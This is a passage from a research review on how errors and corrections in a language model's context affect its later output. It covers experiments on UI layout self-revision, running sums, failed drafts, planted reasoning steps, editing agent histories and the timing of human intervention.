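The way Li and colleagues trained their models also makes copying unsurprising. They trained the multi-revision model to predict the designer's final layout from earlier versions, so its first output is already its best prediction of that layout. Feeding this output back in adds no information about what the designer wanted, so the best prediction should stay roughly the same, and an ideal model trained this way would copy its first output every time.

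Copying can also mean that a model has finished revising. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a point where a revision changed nothing, after 2.6 rounds on average. Another model judged ten of these abstracts and preferred the final version to both the original and the first revision every time. Polishing an abstract is easier than designing a screen, and a model judge may favor the style that models write in. Still, a high rate of identical output doesn't by itself show that the output is poor.

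The multi-revision model was also handicapped because its only screenshot was of the initial layout. It received later versions only as code, so it revised them without seeing how they looked. The direct model did receive a screenshot of the layout to be improved, but its score only went from 23.2 to 22.6 over three rounds, so a screenshot alone was not enough.

Li and colleagues don't report how often the model copied itself after receiving a designer's version. That figure would show whether human input stops the copying. The flat scores in rounds 2 and 3 suggest that the copying resumed, but the model may equally have made changes that didn't help.

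The closest evidence comes from *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), an independent researcher's experiment with small models. In each of 144 sequences, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.0 Flash revised an answer ten times, on tasks covering arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. With no outside input, the share of the text that changed per round fell from about 19 percent in the first rounds to about 9 percent in rounds 6 and 7. In half of the sequences, the model received a single outside check in round 3, such as a calculation or a verified fact, and the text changed 28 percent more in round 4 than in round 2. So one piece of outside information can make a model revise more again. However, the check was not a human edit, and the 28 percent increase in change doesn't show whether the text became more accurate.

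### What the designer's version gave the model

Li and colleagues say their test simulates a person correcting the model's errors early in the process, but it differs from that in several ways.

The designers had revised PLay's layouts in sessions recorded beforehand, and the experiment replayed their work to Gemini. Gemini received the designer's version in round 1, before it had produced anything. The designers therefore never saw the output of the model they were supposedly correcting, and nobody pointed out or repaired any mistakes Gemini made later.

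The term "one human edit" is also misleading, because the model received a snapshot of the whole layout at a random point in the session, including everything the designer had done until then. If the sessions resembled those of Xie and colleagues, a snapshot from the middle would reflect about four minutes of professional work and several hundred logged operations.

More importantly, the snapshot came from the same session as the reference layout, so it reveals part of that layout. For example, a designer who replaces a list with a grid of pictures will usually keep the grid until the end.

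This matters most for the best result. If the model receives ten versions drawn evenly at random from a session, the latest will on average come from 91 percent of the way through, when the layout is nearly finished. The model's instructions are to follow the edits and make further improvements. It could score near 10.5 largely by returning the latest version with a few changes.

The model probably did more than that when it had only one version to work from. The single-revision model scored 13.7 in this condition, better than its 22.3 without a designer's version and better than the multi-revision model's 17.1. The designers' own layouts scored 21.2 three quarters of the way through and much worse before that, so a random mix of unfinished versions would probably score worse than 13.7 if nobody improved them. This is fairly good evidence that a model can complete a design a person began,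 which may be the paper's most practical result.

At temperature 2, with no human input, the multi-revision model scored 18.4 in round 1, 1.3 points behind the run with a designer's version. By round 3, the difference was 0.7 points. Li and colleagues ran the designer condition only at temperature 0, so they compared human input with a weaker form of self-revision than they had available.

Some of the 6.1-point advantage could come from more varied output rather than better individual layouts. At temperature 0, a model tends to produce similar layouts, and FID penalizes a set that varies less than the reference set. Raising the temperature adds variety, as does giving the model a different designer's version for each screen. Variety is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since the single-revision model's score of 13.7 is well below any score reached by changing the temperature.

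### Early guidance without a late comparison

Li and colleagues base their claim about early guidance on supplying the designer's version only in round 1, so they can't compare it with a correction in round 2 or 3. They also don't separate the results by the stage of the session each version came from. A version from the first quarter, when the designers' layouts scored 63.3, might help far less than one from the last quarter.

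Even if early input turned out to work best, the reason might be that it gives the model information about the goal, as in the hypothetical 100-step run. An experiment on timing would have to separate this benefit from that of removing an error before it spreads.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Several explanations fit the lower scores, and each predicts a different result under conditions that Li and colleagues did not run.

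| Possible explanation | Condition to add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's version reveals the reference design | A designer who has not worked on the reference revises the model's own output | The advantage mostly disappears |
| The model mainly returns what the designer did | Score the designer's version by itself | The score is about as good without the model |
| Any professional layout adds style or variety | Supply a designer's version of an unrelated screen | Much of the advantage remains |
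| Self-revision lacks information about the goal | Describe the intended design in words to the self-revising model | Self-revision catches up |
| Self-revision was run at a poor setting | Run both conditions at temperature 2 | The gap stays small |
| Early input prevents later errors | Supply the same version in round 1, 2 or 3, with equally many rounds afterwards | Later input leaves a worse final layout |

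Most of these conditions need no new work from designers, because the RARE+ recordings already contain the required versions. The fresh-designer condition does need new work, but it is also the most informative. It would need a different measure, since FID against one group's final layouts rewards agreement with that group. People who don't know how each layout was made could compare the results instead.

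Human correction might well keep an advantage under that test. Tao and colleagues also had people revise language models' answers, again with no outside information. In nearly every combination of task and model, the people's helpful changes at least balanced their harmful ones. This held even for film ratings, where the models started out ahead. When models revised each other's film ratings, they nearly always made them worse. But the questions were short and had definite answers, and the people were crowdworkers, so it remains unclear whether designers would do as well with a model's layouts.

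### Later work on layouts and interfaces

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-round comparison since Li and colleagues posted their paper in May 2024. They worked around the echo chamber by adding designers' versions, but left open how a model might correct such errors automatically. Later work has made some progress on this. For example, *Seeing is Improving* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose self-revision improved its graphics once it was trained to revise them and could see them.

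Other researchers have used designers' work mainly for training. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Leung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an interface generator on designers' comments, sketches and direct changes. For *FigmaTrace* (2026), the company Patronus AI recorded more than 200 hours of expert work in Figma and turned it into 3,469 public examples. The company used the recordings to train models that operate design software, but they could also support a new version of the layout experiment.

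The closest study to a controlled follow-up is *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than *Revision Matters*. The researchers had two models generate 200 websites, gathered criticism of each site from different sources, and gave it to the same repair model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the same instructions. Only the criticism varied, so differences in the reviser's skill could not affect the comparison.

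Some criticism came from 24 people who used the sites and wrote down what was wrong, and some came from a model that watched recordings of them and noted where they got confused. The automatic sources were an agent that operated the sites and a program that only read their code. A separate agent then attempted 100 tasks on the original and repaired sites.

| Source of the criticism | Tasks completed, Inkling Small's sites | Tasks completed, Qwen 3.8 27B's sites |
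|---|---|---|
| None, original site | 81% | 94% |
| Written by users | 83% | 93% |
| Recordings of users | 85% | 94% |
| Agent operating the site | 86% | 95% |
| Program reading the code | 86% | 97% |

Criticism from people did no better than automatic criticism here, and written comments did slightly worse. In the code-reading condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote both the criticism and the repair, so a model revising without human help matched or beat every human source. This experiment, in which the people had no private knowledge of a reference design, found the opposite of *Revision Matters*.

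The differences are a few tasks in 100, however, and the sources gave unequal amounts of criticism. The code reader listed about 15 problems per site, while the other sources listed two to four. Task completion by an agent is also a poor measure of whether a person would find the site pleasant or clear, which is where human comments might help most. The study had a single round of repair and no condition where the repair model worked without criticism, so it compares sources of feedback but doesn't test whether any of them keeps errors from building up over several rounds.

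The order changed when Li, Ge and colleagues trained the original models on the repaired sites and had them build new ones. Training on repairs based on recordings of users worked best, raising task completion from 78.8 to 84.8 percent for Inkling Small and from 83.7 to 90.8 percent for Qwen. Training on repairs based on code reading lowered Inkling Small's rate to 71.7 percent. People who compared the new sites without knowing their origin also gave the highest ratings to those from models trained on the recording-based repairs, although the margins of error overlapped. Human input contributed more to later websites than to the repair of existing ones, whereas in *Revision Matters* nearly all the benefit of human input came during generation.

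## Experiments that plant errors in a model's context or remove them

In the layout experiment, the designer's version gave the model so much information about the goal that the results can't show whether removing errors helped. Other researchers have isolated the effect of errors by adding them to a model's context or removing them while leaving the rest of the task unchanged. These experiments involve no people, but they measure how much the errors that a person would correct harm the model's later output.

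### Wrong totals in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total without showing any working. To test for self-conditioning, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

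They scored only the latest step. If the previous total was 57 when it should have been 60, and the next word was worth 5, 62 counted as correct. Carrying an old mistake forward did not lower the score, so a lower score means that the model made new mistakes.

Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of a long context alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect with a correct history, but their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This second effect, called self-conditioning, did not shrink in larger models and if anything grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it is the downside of a useful ability to learn from examples in the context, since a history of wrong sums gives the model examples of getting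 sums wrong.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. First, these models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. Second, the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn afresh, and the reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers. Step-by-step reasoning alone did not prevent self-conditioning. Gemma 3 models that reasoned in steps, with the steps from earlier turns kept in the history, still became less accurate as the history contained more errors.

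The researchers also tried two remedies. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context. Rechecking did little for the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns worked much better. This removes the bad examples and so lowers the rate of new errors, but it can't repair a total that is already wrong. A person who corrected the total would fix that error but leave the other bad examples in the history.

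Running sums are an artificial task, and evidence from more realistic ones is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of software agents and judged that about 48 percent of those in ALFWorld, a simulated household, resembled self-conditioning, compared with 33 percent for a shopping task and 20 percent for a set of research questions. They acknowledge that judging steps in such tasks is subjective. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports a controlled test in ALFWorld, where inserting one to three failed actions into an agent's history, without changing the state of the household, lowered its success rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points. This drop is much smaller than the collapse that a history full of errors can cause.

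### Failed attempts at the same problem

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, studied how models solve a problem when the context contains a failed attempt at it. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles. Each model attempted the problems with no draft, one failed draft and two failed drafts. The drafts were wrong solutions by the strongest open-weight models on each task, so they were plausible, but they often came from a different model than the one being tested. The researchers instructed models given a draft to check it step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution.

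The last column of the table comes from a further test in which the model was told repeatedly in its instructions that the draft was wrong and that it must not copy the draft's answer. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and task | No draft | One failed draft | Two failed drafts | One failed draft, labelled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, AIME 2024 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | not reported |
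| Nemotron-32B, AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 48.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Game of 24 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Redux | 70.6 | 40.5 | 22.0 | 80.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, lost two thirds of its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. GPT-5 gave one fewer correct answer out of 160. The researchers tested GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on competition mathematics, where their accuracy fell by at most about 8 points.

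The AIME figures come from only 10 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that the strongest open-weight models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, because a second attempt could help on those. The losses would probably be smaller on a full set of problems, which would include many easy ones.

The instruction to check the draft may also have caused some of the drop in scores. On another competition set, GPT-OSS-20B scored 58.6 percent without a draft and 20.5 percent with one. When the researchers removed the instruction to check, the score with the draft rose to 42.3 percent. On science questions, however, removing it lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 34.2 to 22.7 percent.

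Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers, to study how drafts mislead models. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. By this measure, solutions that models wrote after reading a failed draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote without it, even when the instructions no longer included an invitation to reuse sound ideas. Cheng and colleagues call this pull towards the failed draft contextual drag.

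Accurately labeling the draft as wrong raised accuracy in 39 of the 48 combinations of model and task, but restored it to the no-draft level in only six. Five of those six were on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test, where learning that one of four options is wrong also makes the question easier. The label lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on all four competition sets.

Models that recognized an error in the draft did not always recover from it. In attempts where the model had judged the draft to be wrong, Nemotron-32B solved 93.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, more than it did without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved 28.5 percent, still far below its normal 51.9 percent.

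### Why thinking helped in one experiment and not the other

The two papers tested reasoning models with contexts that differed in several ways, so their seemingly conflicting results can both be right. Sinha and colleagues found that a history of wrong answers did not affect Qwen3 thinking models, while Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, also in thinking mode, lost 24 points on AIME 2024 after reading a single failed draft.

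| | Running sum | Failed drafts |
|---|---|---|
| What the context contained | Bare totals, with no working | A full worked solution |
| What the error concerned | Earlier turns | The problem the model had to solve |
| What the instructions asked for | The next total | A check of the draft, then a new solution |
| How hard the task was | Simple addition | Problems that strong open-weight models often fail |

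Thinking seems to protect a model from earlier errors when it can start again, but much less when it has to work through the failed attempt. A thinking model can add up the numbers again without consulting its earlier totals, which contain no reasoning to follow. But it can hardly ignore a draft it has been told to check, so it has to read through a plausible line of reasoning on a problem where it has no easy alternative.

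This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither group varied these conditions one at a time. A change of subject also doesn't fully protect a model from the influence of earlier text, at least for models that answer immediately. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) planted a "Yes" or "No" in a model's own earlier turn and found that it shifted the model's answer to a different question.

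### One altered step

In a third kind of experiment, researchers put an error into a solution the model is still writing. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step, for example by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong answer, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They classified each continuation as a bypass if the model reached the right answer as if the altered step were not there, a self-correction if it pointed out the error and recovered, or error propagation if it ended with a wrong answer.

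The table shows how often the altered step led to a wrong answer.

| Model | School arithmetic | General knowledge | Harder reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma bypassed nearly all the errors in school arithmetic. Because the type of error differed between the task sets, Jia and Mu also made the same kind of numerical change in a harder arithmetic task, where 64.5 percent of the altered steps led to a wrong answer. They conclude that models rely on their written steps mainly when a task is hard for them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only one of the three models trained for reasoning, was much less likely to follow the error, which agrees with the running-sum result.

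The position of the error also mattered. Across the three task sets, Gemma gave a wrong final answer in 33.5 percent of cases when the altered step came a quarter of the way through, and in 22.5 percent when it came three quarters of the way through. Part of the reason is that an early error has more steps left to affect.

The distinction between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify the continuations, and the share of bypasses among recovered cases ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on that model's instructions. The share of wrong answers doesn't depend on those instructions, but automatic scoring inflated it for the harder reasoning tasks. Two people read a random sample and found a share of 24 percent for those tasks, compared with 44 percent under the automatic labels. The lower figure is still above the 15 percent for general knowledge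 and the zero for school arithmetic.

If these results carry over to real errors, a person gains little by correcting mistakes on easy tasks, because the model would usually have reached the right answer anyway. On hard tasks, a correction could prevent a wrong answer in a large share of cases. But planted errors differ from a model's own. Jia and Mu used only questions the model had already answered correctly, so they were all questions it could solve. When a model makes its own mistake, the weakness that caused it may well lead the model to repeat it after someone removes it.

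### The same wrong answer, several times over

In *Revision Matters*, a model that received no correction mostly returned its previous layout. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted the same wrong answer in several of the model's earlier turns to test the effect. The user repeated the question each time without objecting. In a separate condition, the user suggested the wrong answer.

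On spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37 percent after errors in their own turns and 39 percent after an error from the user. User errors therefore did about as much damage as the models' own, which matters because people who correct models are sometimes wrong.

Three smaller models did worse with nearly every repetition. Their accuracy fell by 10 to 42 percent after one planted mistake and by 24 to 62 percent after five. To test for copying, Nam and colleagues looked only at wrong answers to difficult four-option science questions. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would match the planted one a third of the time. After two planted mistakes, seven small models matched it in 45 to 87 percent of their wrong answers. After ten, they matched it in 75 to 99 percent. The researchers picked the planted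 answers at random, so the models might never have made these mistakes on their own.

The contextual drag experiment also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score fell by at most about 5 points after one failed draft. The model did much worse in the experiment by Nam and colleagues, possibly because they limited its thinking to 2,048 tokens and did not ask it to check the earlier answers. The size of the effect on a strong model appears to depend heavily on how much it can reason and what it is asked to do.

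Training on conversations with planted mistakes made small models much better at resisting such mistakes. For example, it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on school science questions from 71.6 to 91.5 percent when a user had suggested a wrong answer. But the same training did not reliably help models improve on their own failed attempts over several turns. Nam and colleagues explain that ignoring a bad answer preserves an ability the model already has, while a model that failed unaided also has to find a new solution.

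### Deleting an error or marking it as wrong

A person who finds an error can replace it, delete it, or leave it in place and add a note. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared several of these options in conversations where a user insisted more and more strongly on a wrong answer to a factual question. Shnaidman tried different ways of undoing the effect of this pressure on seven small and medium-sized open-weight models, using two sets of 500 questions, which makes 14 combinations of model and question set. A combination counted as restored only if the model's accuracy, confidence and preference for the wrong answer all returned almost exactly to their levels without the pressure.

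| Attempted repair | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User withdraws the claim | 2 |
| User or system message says to ignore the claim | 2 |
| Model has to verify its answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the facts replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Conversation, or the part with the pressure, deleted | 14 |

Deletion was almost certain to pass this test because it returns the model to the situation used as the standard. The test is also strict. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 93 percent under pressure. An instruction to ignore the pressure lowered this to 11 percent, close to the normal 10 percent. On harder questions, the same instruction lowered the probability only from 97 to 34 percent, compared with a normal 8 percent.

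Deleting only some of the user's messages left part of the effect in place. In the five combinations with the largest effects, the full conversation raised the probability of the wrong answer by 46 percentage points. The increase was still 28 points after Shnaidman removed the user's two strongest messages, and it disappeared only when all of the user's messages were gone. Correcting only one of the two 484,000s in the auction sum may therefore help less than half as much as correcting both.

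The experiments of Cheng and colleagues allow a similar comparison for failed drafts. In one remedy, the model first wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft. It then extracted the steps of the draft that looked correct and useful, and solved the problem with only those steps in its context. For GPT-OSS-20B on difficult science questions, accuracy was 47.0 percent with no draft, 16.9 percent with a failed draft, 32.1 percent with the same draft labelled as wrong, and 43.7 percent with the filtered draft. Across the three task sets where they tested it, filtering gave higher accuracy than labelling in 16 of 18 comparisons, even though the model had to find the errors itself. However, filtering took more computation, and the final prompt no longer included an instruction to check the draft, so removing the errors may not explain the whole difference.

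These experiments suggest that when an error exists only in the text, replacing or deleting it, along with everything that depends on it, should work better than leaving it there with a note that it is wrong. None of the experiments tested this with people making the corrections.

Replacing an error should usually work better than deleting it, because deletion only lets the model try again. *AhaPro* (2026) tested deletion on picture puzzles with two models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max. Deleting a model's earlier reasoning, while keeping a summary of the evidence against its answer, made the models 32 and 39 percentage points less likely to stick to the wrong answer, but the share of correct answers rose only slightly. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they deleted earlier drafts in text revision. In *AhaPro*, deletion also caused more errors when the model had been right,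 because it removed good reasoning along with bad.

Deleting a model's errors from its context can help more once the model has received the information it lacked. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) discusses conversations in which the user explains a task bit by bit and the assistant commits to an early misreading. It cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that leaving the assistant's earlier replies out of the context recovers much of the lost accuracy.

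A note can also work well if it supplies the right answer. When Shnaidman kept the whole conversation and added trusted evidence taken from the answer key, average accuracy was 93 percent, compared with 37 percent after an instruction to ignore the user's claim. The notes that worked poorly in these experiments were instructions to disregard something, with no correct information to replace it.

### Errors that also exist outside the text

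The inference changes for software agents because their mistakes can leave wrong database entries or calendar bookings, which editing the conversation doesn't undo. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the history doesn't match the outside world.

In their first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each slot. The researchers paused 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history in different ways and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. None of these edits removed the wrong value from the grid. The researchers measured how many of the next few unfinished slots, usually including the wrong one, held the right value at the end.

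| Edit to the history | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Note with no useful content | 51% |
| Truthful note that names the error and gives the right value | 66% |
| History rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The rewritten history reduced performance even though it contained the right value. One likely reason is that the new agent had no cause to revisit a slot that appeared finished. But most of the loss was in other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that loss. The two edits also differed in where the value appeared and who seemed to have written it, so truthfulness may not account for the whole difference in their effects.

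In a follow-up, a note giving only the right value raised the score by 12 points, compared with 16 for the full note. A note that identified the error without giving the right value had no clear effect. This matches the results for labelled drafts.

In the second experiment, agents worked in a simulated set of everyday apps, and the researchers varied whether an action had taken effect as well as whether the app's message reported success or failure. When the action had not taken effect, agents completed 45 percent of tasks after a truthful failure message and 28 percent after a false success message. When it had taken effect, they completed 49 percent after a truthful success message and 38 percent after a false failure message. The false failure message often made Claude Sonnet 5 repeat completed work. In tasks where the original action had added a record to a database, the model added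 the record again in 51 percent of runs after the false message, compared with 4 percent after the truthful one.

A person correcting an agent should therefore repair the file or database entry itself and make sure the history describes the repair. If they can't make the repair, these results favor leaving the error visible and adding a note with the correct value, so that the agent can fix it.

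## Experiments that correct one step, and where correction works best

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the errors. In others, the model makes its own mistakes, and researchers correct one step or one answer and count how often the result is then correct. Many of the models they used date from 2022 to 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the differences between conditions are more likely to hold for newer models.

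### A person edits one sentence

Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, had people correct GPT-3's written reasoning on twelve sets of questions, eight of them arithmetic. To decide which problems needed a person, they had the model solve each one five times and measured how much the answers disagreed using entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the five samples that gave each answer. Entropy is 0 when all five agree and highest when all five differ.

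The 40 percent of problems with the highest entropy went to a person, who read the model's most probable solution and could do one of three things:

- **Change a sentence.** The model had written 3 × 100 + 8 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 303, and the person changed the result to 383.
- **Delete a sentence.** The question asked how many oranges a boy had. The model correctly reached 8, then subtracted the 9 sweets he had bought.
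- **Add a sentence.** A park had 36 willows and 47 oaks, and the model answered that there were 47 more oaks than willows. The person added the missing subtraction.

The model then gave its final answer from the edited solution. The person had already found the error and fixed the step, so the model had little left to do.

Disagreement among the samples predicted errors well in arithmetic. On the SingleEq problem set, all five samples agreed on 73 percent of the problems, and 98 percent of those answers were right, compared with 51 percent on the rest. Disagreement predicted errors poorly on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, where a third of the unanimous answers were wrong.

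The edits raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points on the arithmetic sets. A majority vote among the same five samples, with no person involved, raised it by about 3.3 points, and combining the two raised it by 6.4. The person therefore added about 3 points to the gain from voting alone.

On SingleEq, checking and editing a solution took about 30 seconds, half the time a person needed to solve the problem from scratch. People checked only 40 percent of the problems, so the average across all problems was 12 seconds. Editing and voting together gave 94.1 percent accuracy, slightly higher than the 93.2 percent people achieved when they solved every problem themselves.

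Cai and colleagues report that up to half of the wrong answers became correct once someone had fixed a faulty intermediate step, though the share varied by task. When people checked every solution, accuracy rose from 49.2 to 93.8 percent on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words. On GSM8K, a harder arithmetic set, it rose only from 56.5 to 63.8 percent, which means about one in six wrong answers became correct. On questions about coin flips, it didn't rise at all. Editing a sentence could not help when the model had misunderstood the question or chosen the wrong approach.

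### A location without a repair

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words and keeping track of shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, at least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, a program did most of this work. Language models were much worse than people at finding the first wrong step. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in only 53 percent of cases.

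The researchers then had PaLM 2 try again from the known error locations. They deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, sampled new versions of that step until one differed from the original, and let the model continue. They gave the model neither an explanation of the error nor a corrected step. Depending on the task, this corrected 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers and made up to 11 percent of the right ones wrong. People had supplied most of the locations, but in advance and without time pressure, so the locations served as oracle feedback in this test.

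The error's location was probably enough because the model was capable of these tasks. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on 334 very hard mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 128 attempts. The same model compared its failed solution with a reference solution, identified the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. The researchers then had it continue from different starting points.

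| What the model continued from | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once, out of 334 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| The steps before the first error | 0.07% | 31 |
| Those steps and the original wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
| Those steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| Those steps and a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

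Restarting from just before the error was no better than leaving the error in place. Only a replacement step informed by the reference solution made a large difference, and nearly all attempts still failed. On problems this hard, a person who only points out the mistake would probably help very little.

A person who edits a long solution also has to deal with the steps that follow. In tests described in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), researchers deleted or reworded single steps and left the rest in place. This rarely affected whether the model could reach the right answer, because other steps contained the same information. None of these edits corrected an error, but other steps that repeat an error could cancel out its correction, as the second 484,000 could in the auction sum. Tyen and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting everything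 after the error.

### Explanations that models fail to use

In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini rather than a person. Whenever a model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini explained which step was wrong and how to reach the right answer. It had access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its message. The model being corrected then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

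These explanations helped much more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, they raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy by 27 points, to 73 percent. But every model leveled off below the accuracy it would have reached if it had used all the sound feedback. On AIME, even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short.

The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to classify the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never got right by cause of failure. Depending on the version and the test, o4-mini attributed 63 to 100 percent of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the others to faults in the feedback. Two people labeled a sample of the failures, and their labels matched o4-mini's 96 percent of the time.

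High confidence, familiar subject matter and long chains of reasoning did not explain the resistance, and different models got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 answers at a time and discarding any the model had already tried did help. Contextual drag may well be part of the cause, since the context contained every failed attempt.

Newer models may be much better at using corrections. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, GPT-5.6 Sol used exact fault reports to fix almost every draft, but the task was revising a text to meet listed requirements, not solving competition mathematics.

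### When to step in

A person could correct the model in the earliest round, at the first error, at the step where the model is most uncertain, or after the overall structure has settled. The best time depends mostly on what the correction provides. Information about the goal should come as early as possible, but a reviewer can repair an error only after it occurs. The model's uncertainty can help the reviewer decide where to look, and it makes sense to wait until the structure has settled before making corrections that shouldn't change it.

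Few experiments vary only the intervention point. In those that do, researchers inserted prepared text, changed a model's internal state or had a stronger model take over. None had a person correct a model as it worked.

### The earliest round

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of timing in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed one piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it partway through the task. The message was always true and had the same content whenever it arrived. They set its timing as a percentage of the number of actions the agent needed with complete instructions. The experiment covered 84 tasks with incomplete instructions and more than 6,000 runs, using models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

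The table covers tasks that required the agent to use various online tools. It shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | Missing information about the goal | Missing information about the data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| At 10% | 78% | 46% |
| At 30% | 50% | 36% |
| At 50% | 44% | 36% |
| At 70% | 39% | 32% |
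| At 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost about three quarters of its benefit between the 10 and 30 percent marks. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple bound:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

Here C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. The bound assumes the agent can't undo those actions. Nearly every action depends on the goal, but an agent can often do useful work, or find the data itself, before anyone tells it which source to use.

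The paper also concludes that information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none, but this is too strong. Late information about the goal made almost no difference, and only information about data sources supplied 90 percent of the way through was clearly worse than none. In code-repair tasks, supplying a missing rule at the 90 percent point still helped, with a success rate of 68 percent compared with 56 percent without the rule. Some of the groups were also very small, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

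These messages filled gaps in the instructions rather than repairing mistakes. The designer's version that helped in round 1 of *Revision Matters* probably worked in much the same way. Users also cannot rely on agents to ask for missing information in time. In a separate test with 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

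Steering also worked better early in two experiments. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports that the same inserted text steered a model's reasoning better at the beginning than in the middle or at the end, though the tests measured safe behavior, not error repair. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal state at a single step as it answered arithmetic questions, and earlier changes were more effective.

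But help at the very start can't respond to anything the model has done. In *PIVOT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on logic puzzles and had a stronger model take over some of its attempts for up to 4,096 tokens. They varied where the takeover began, then tested the small model without help.

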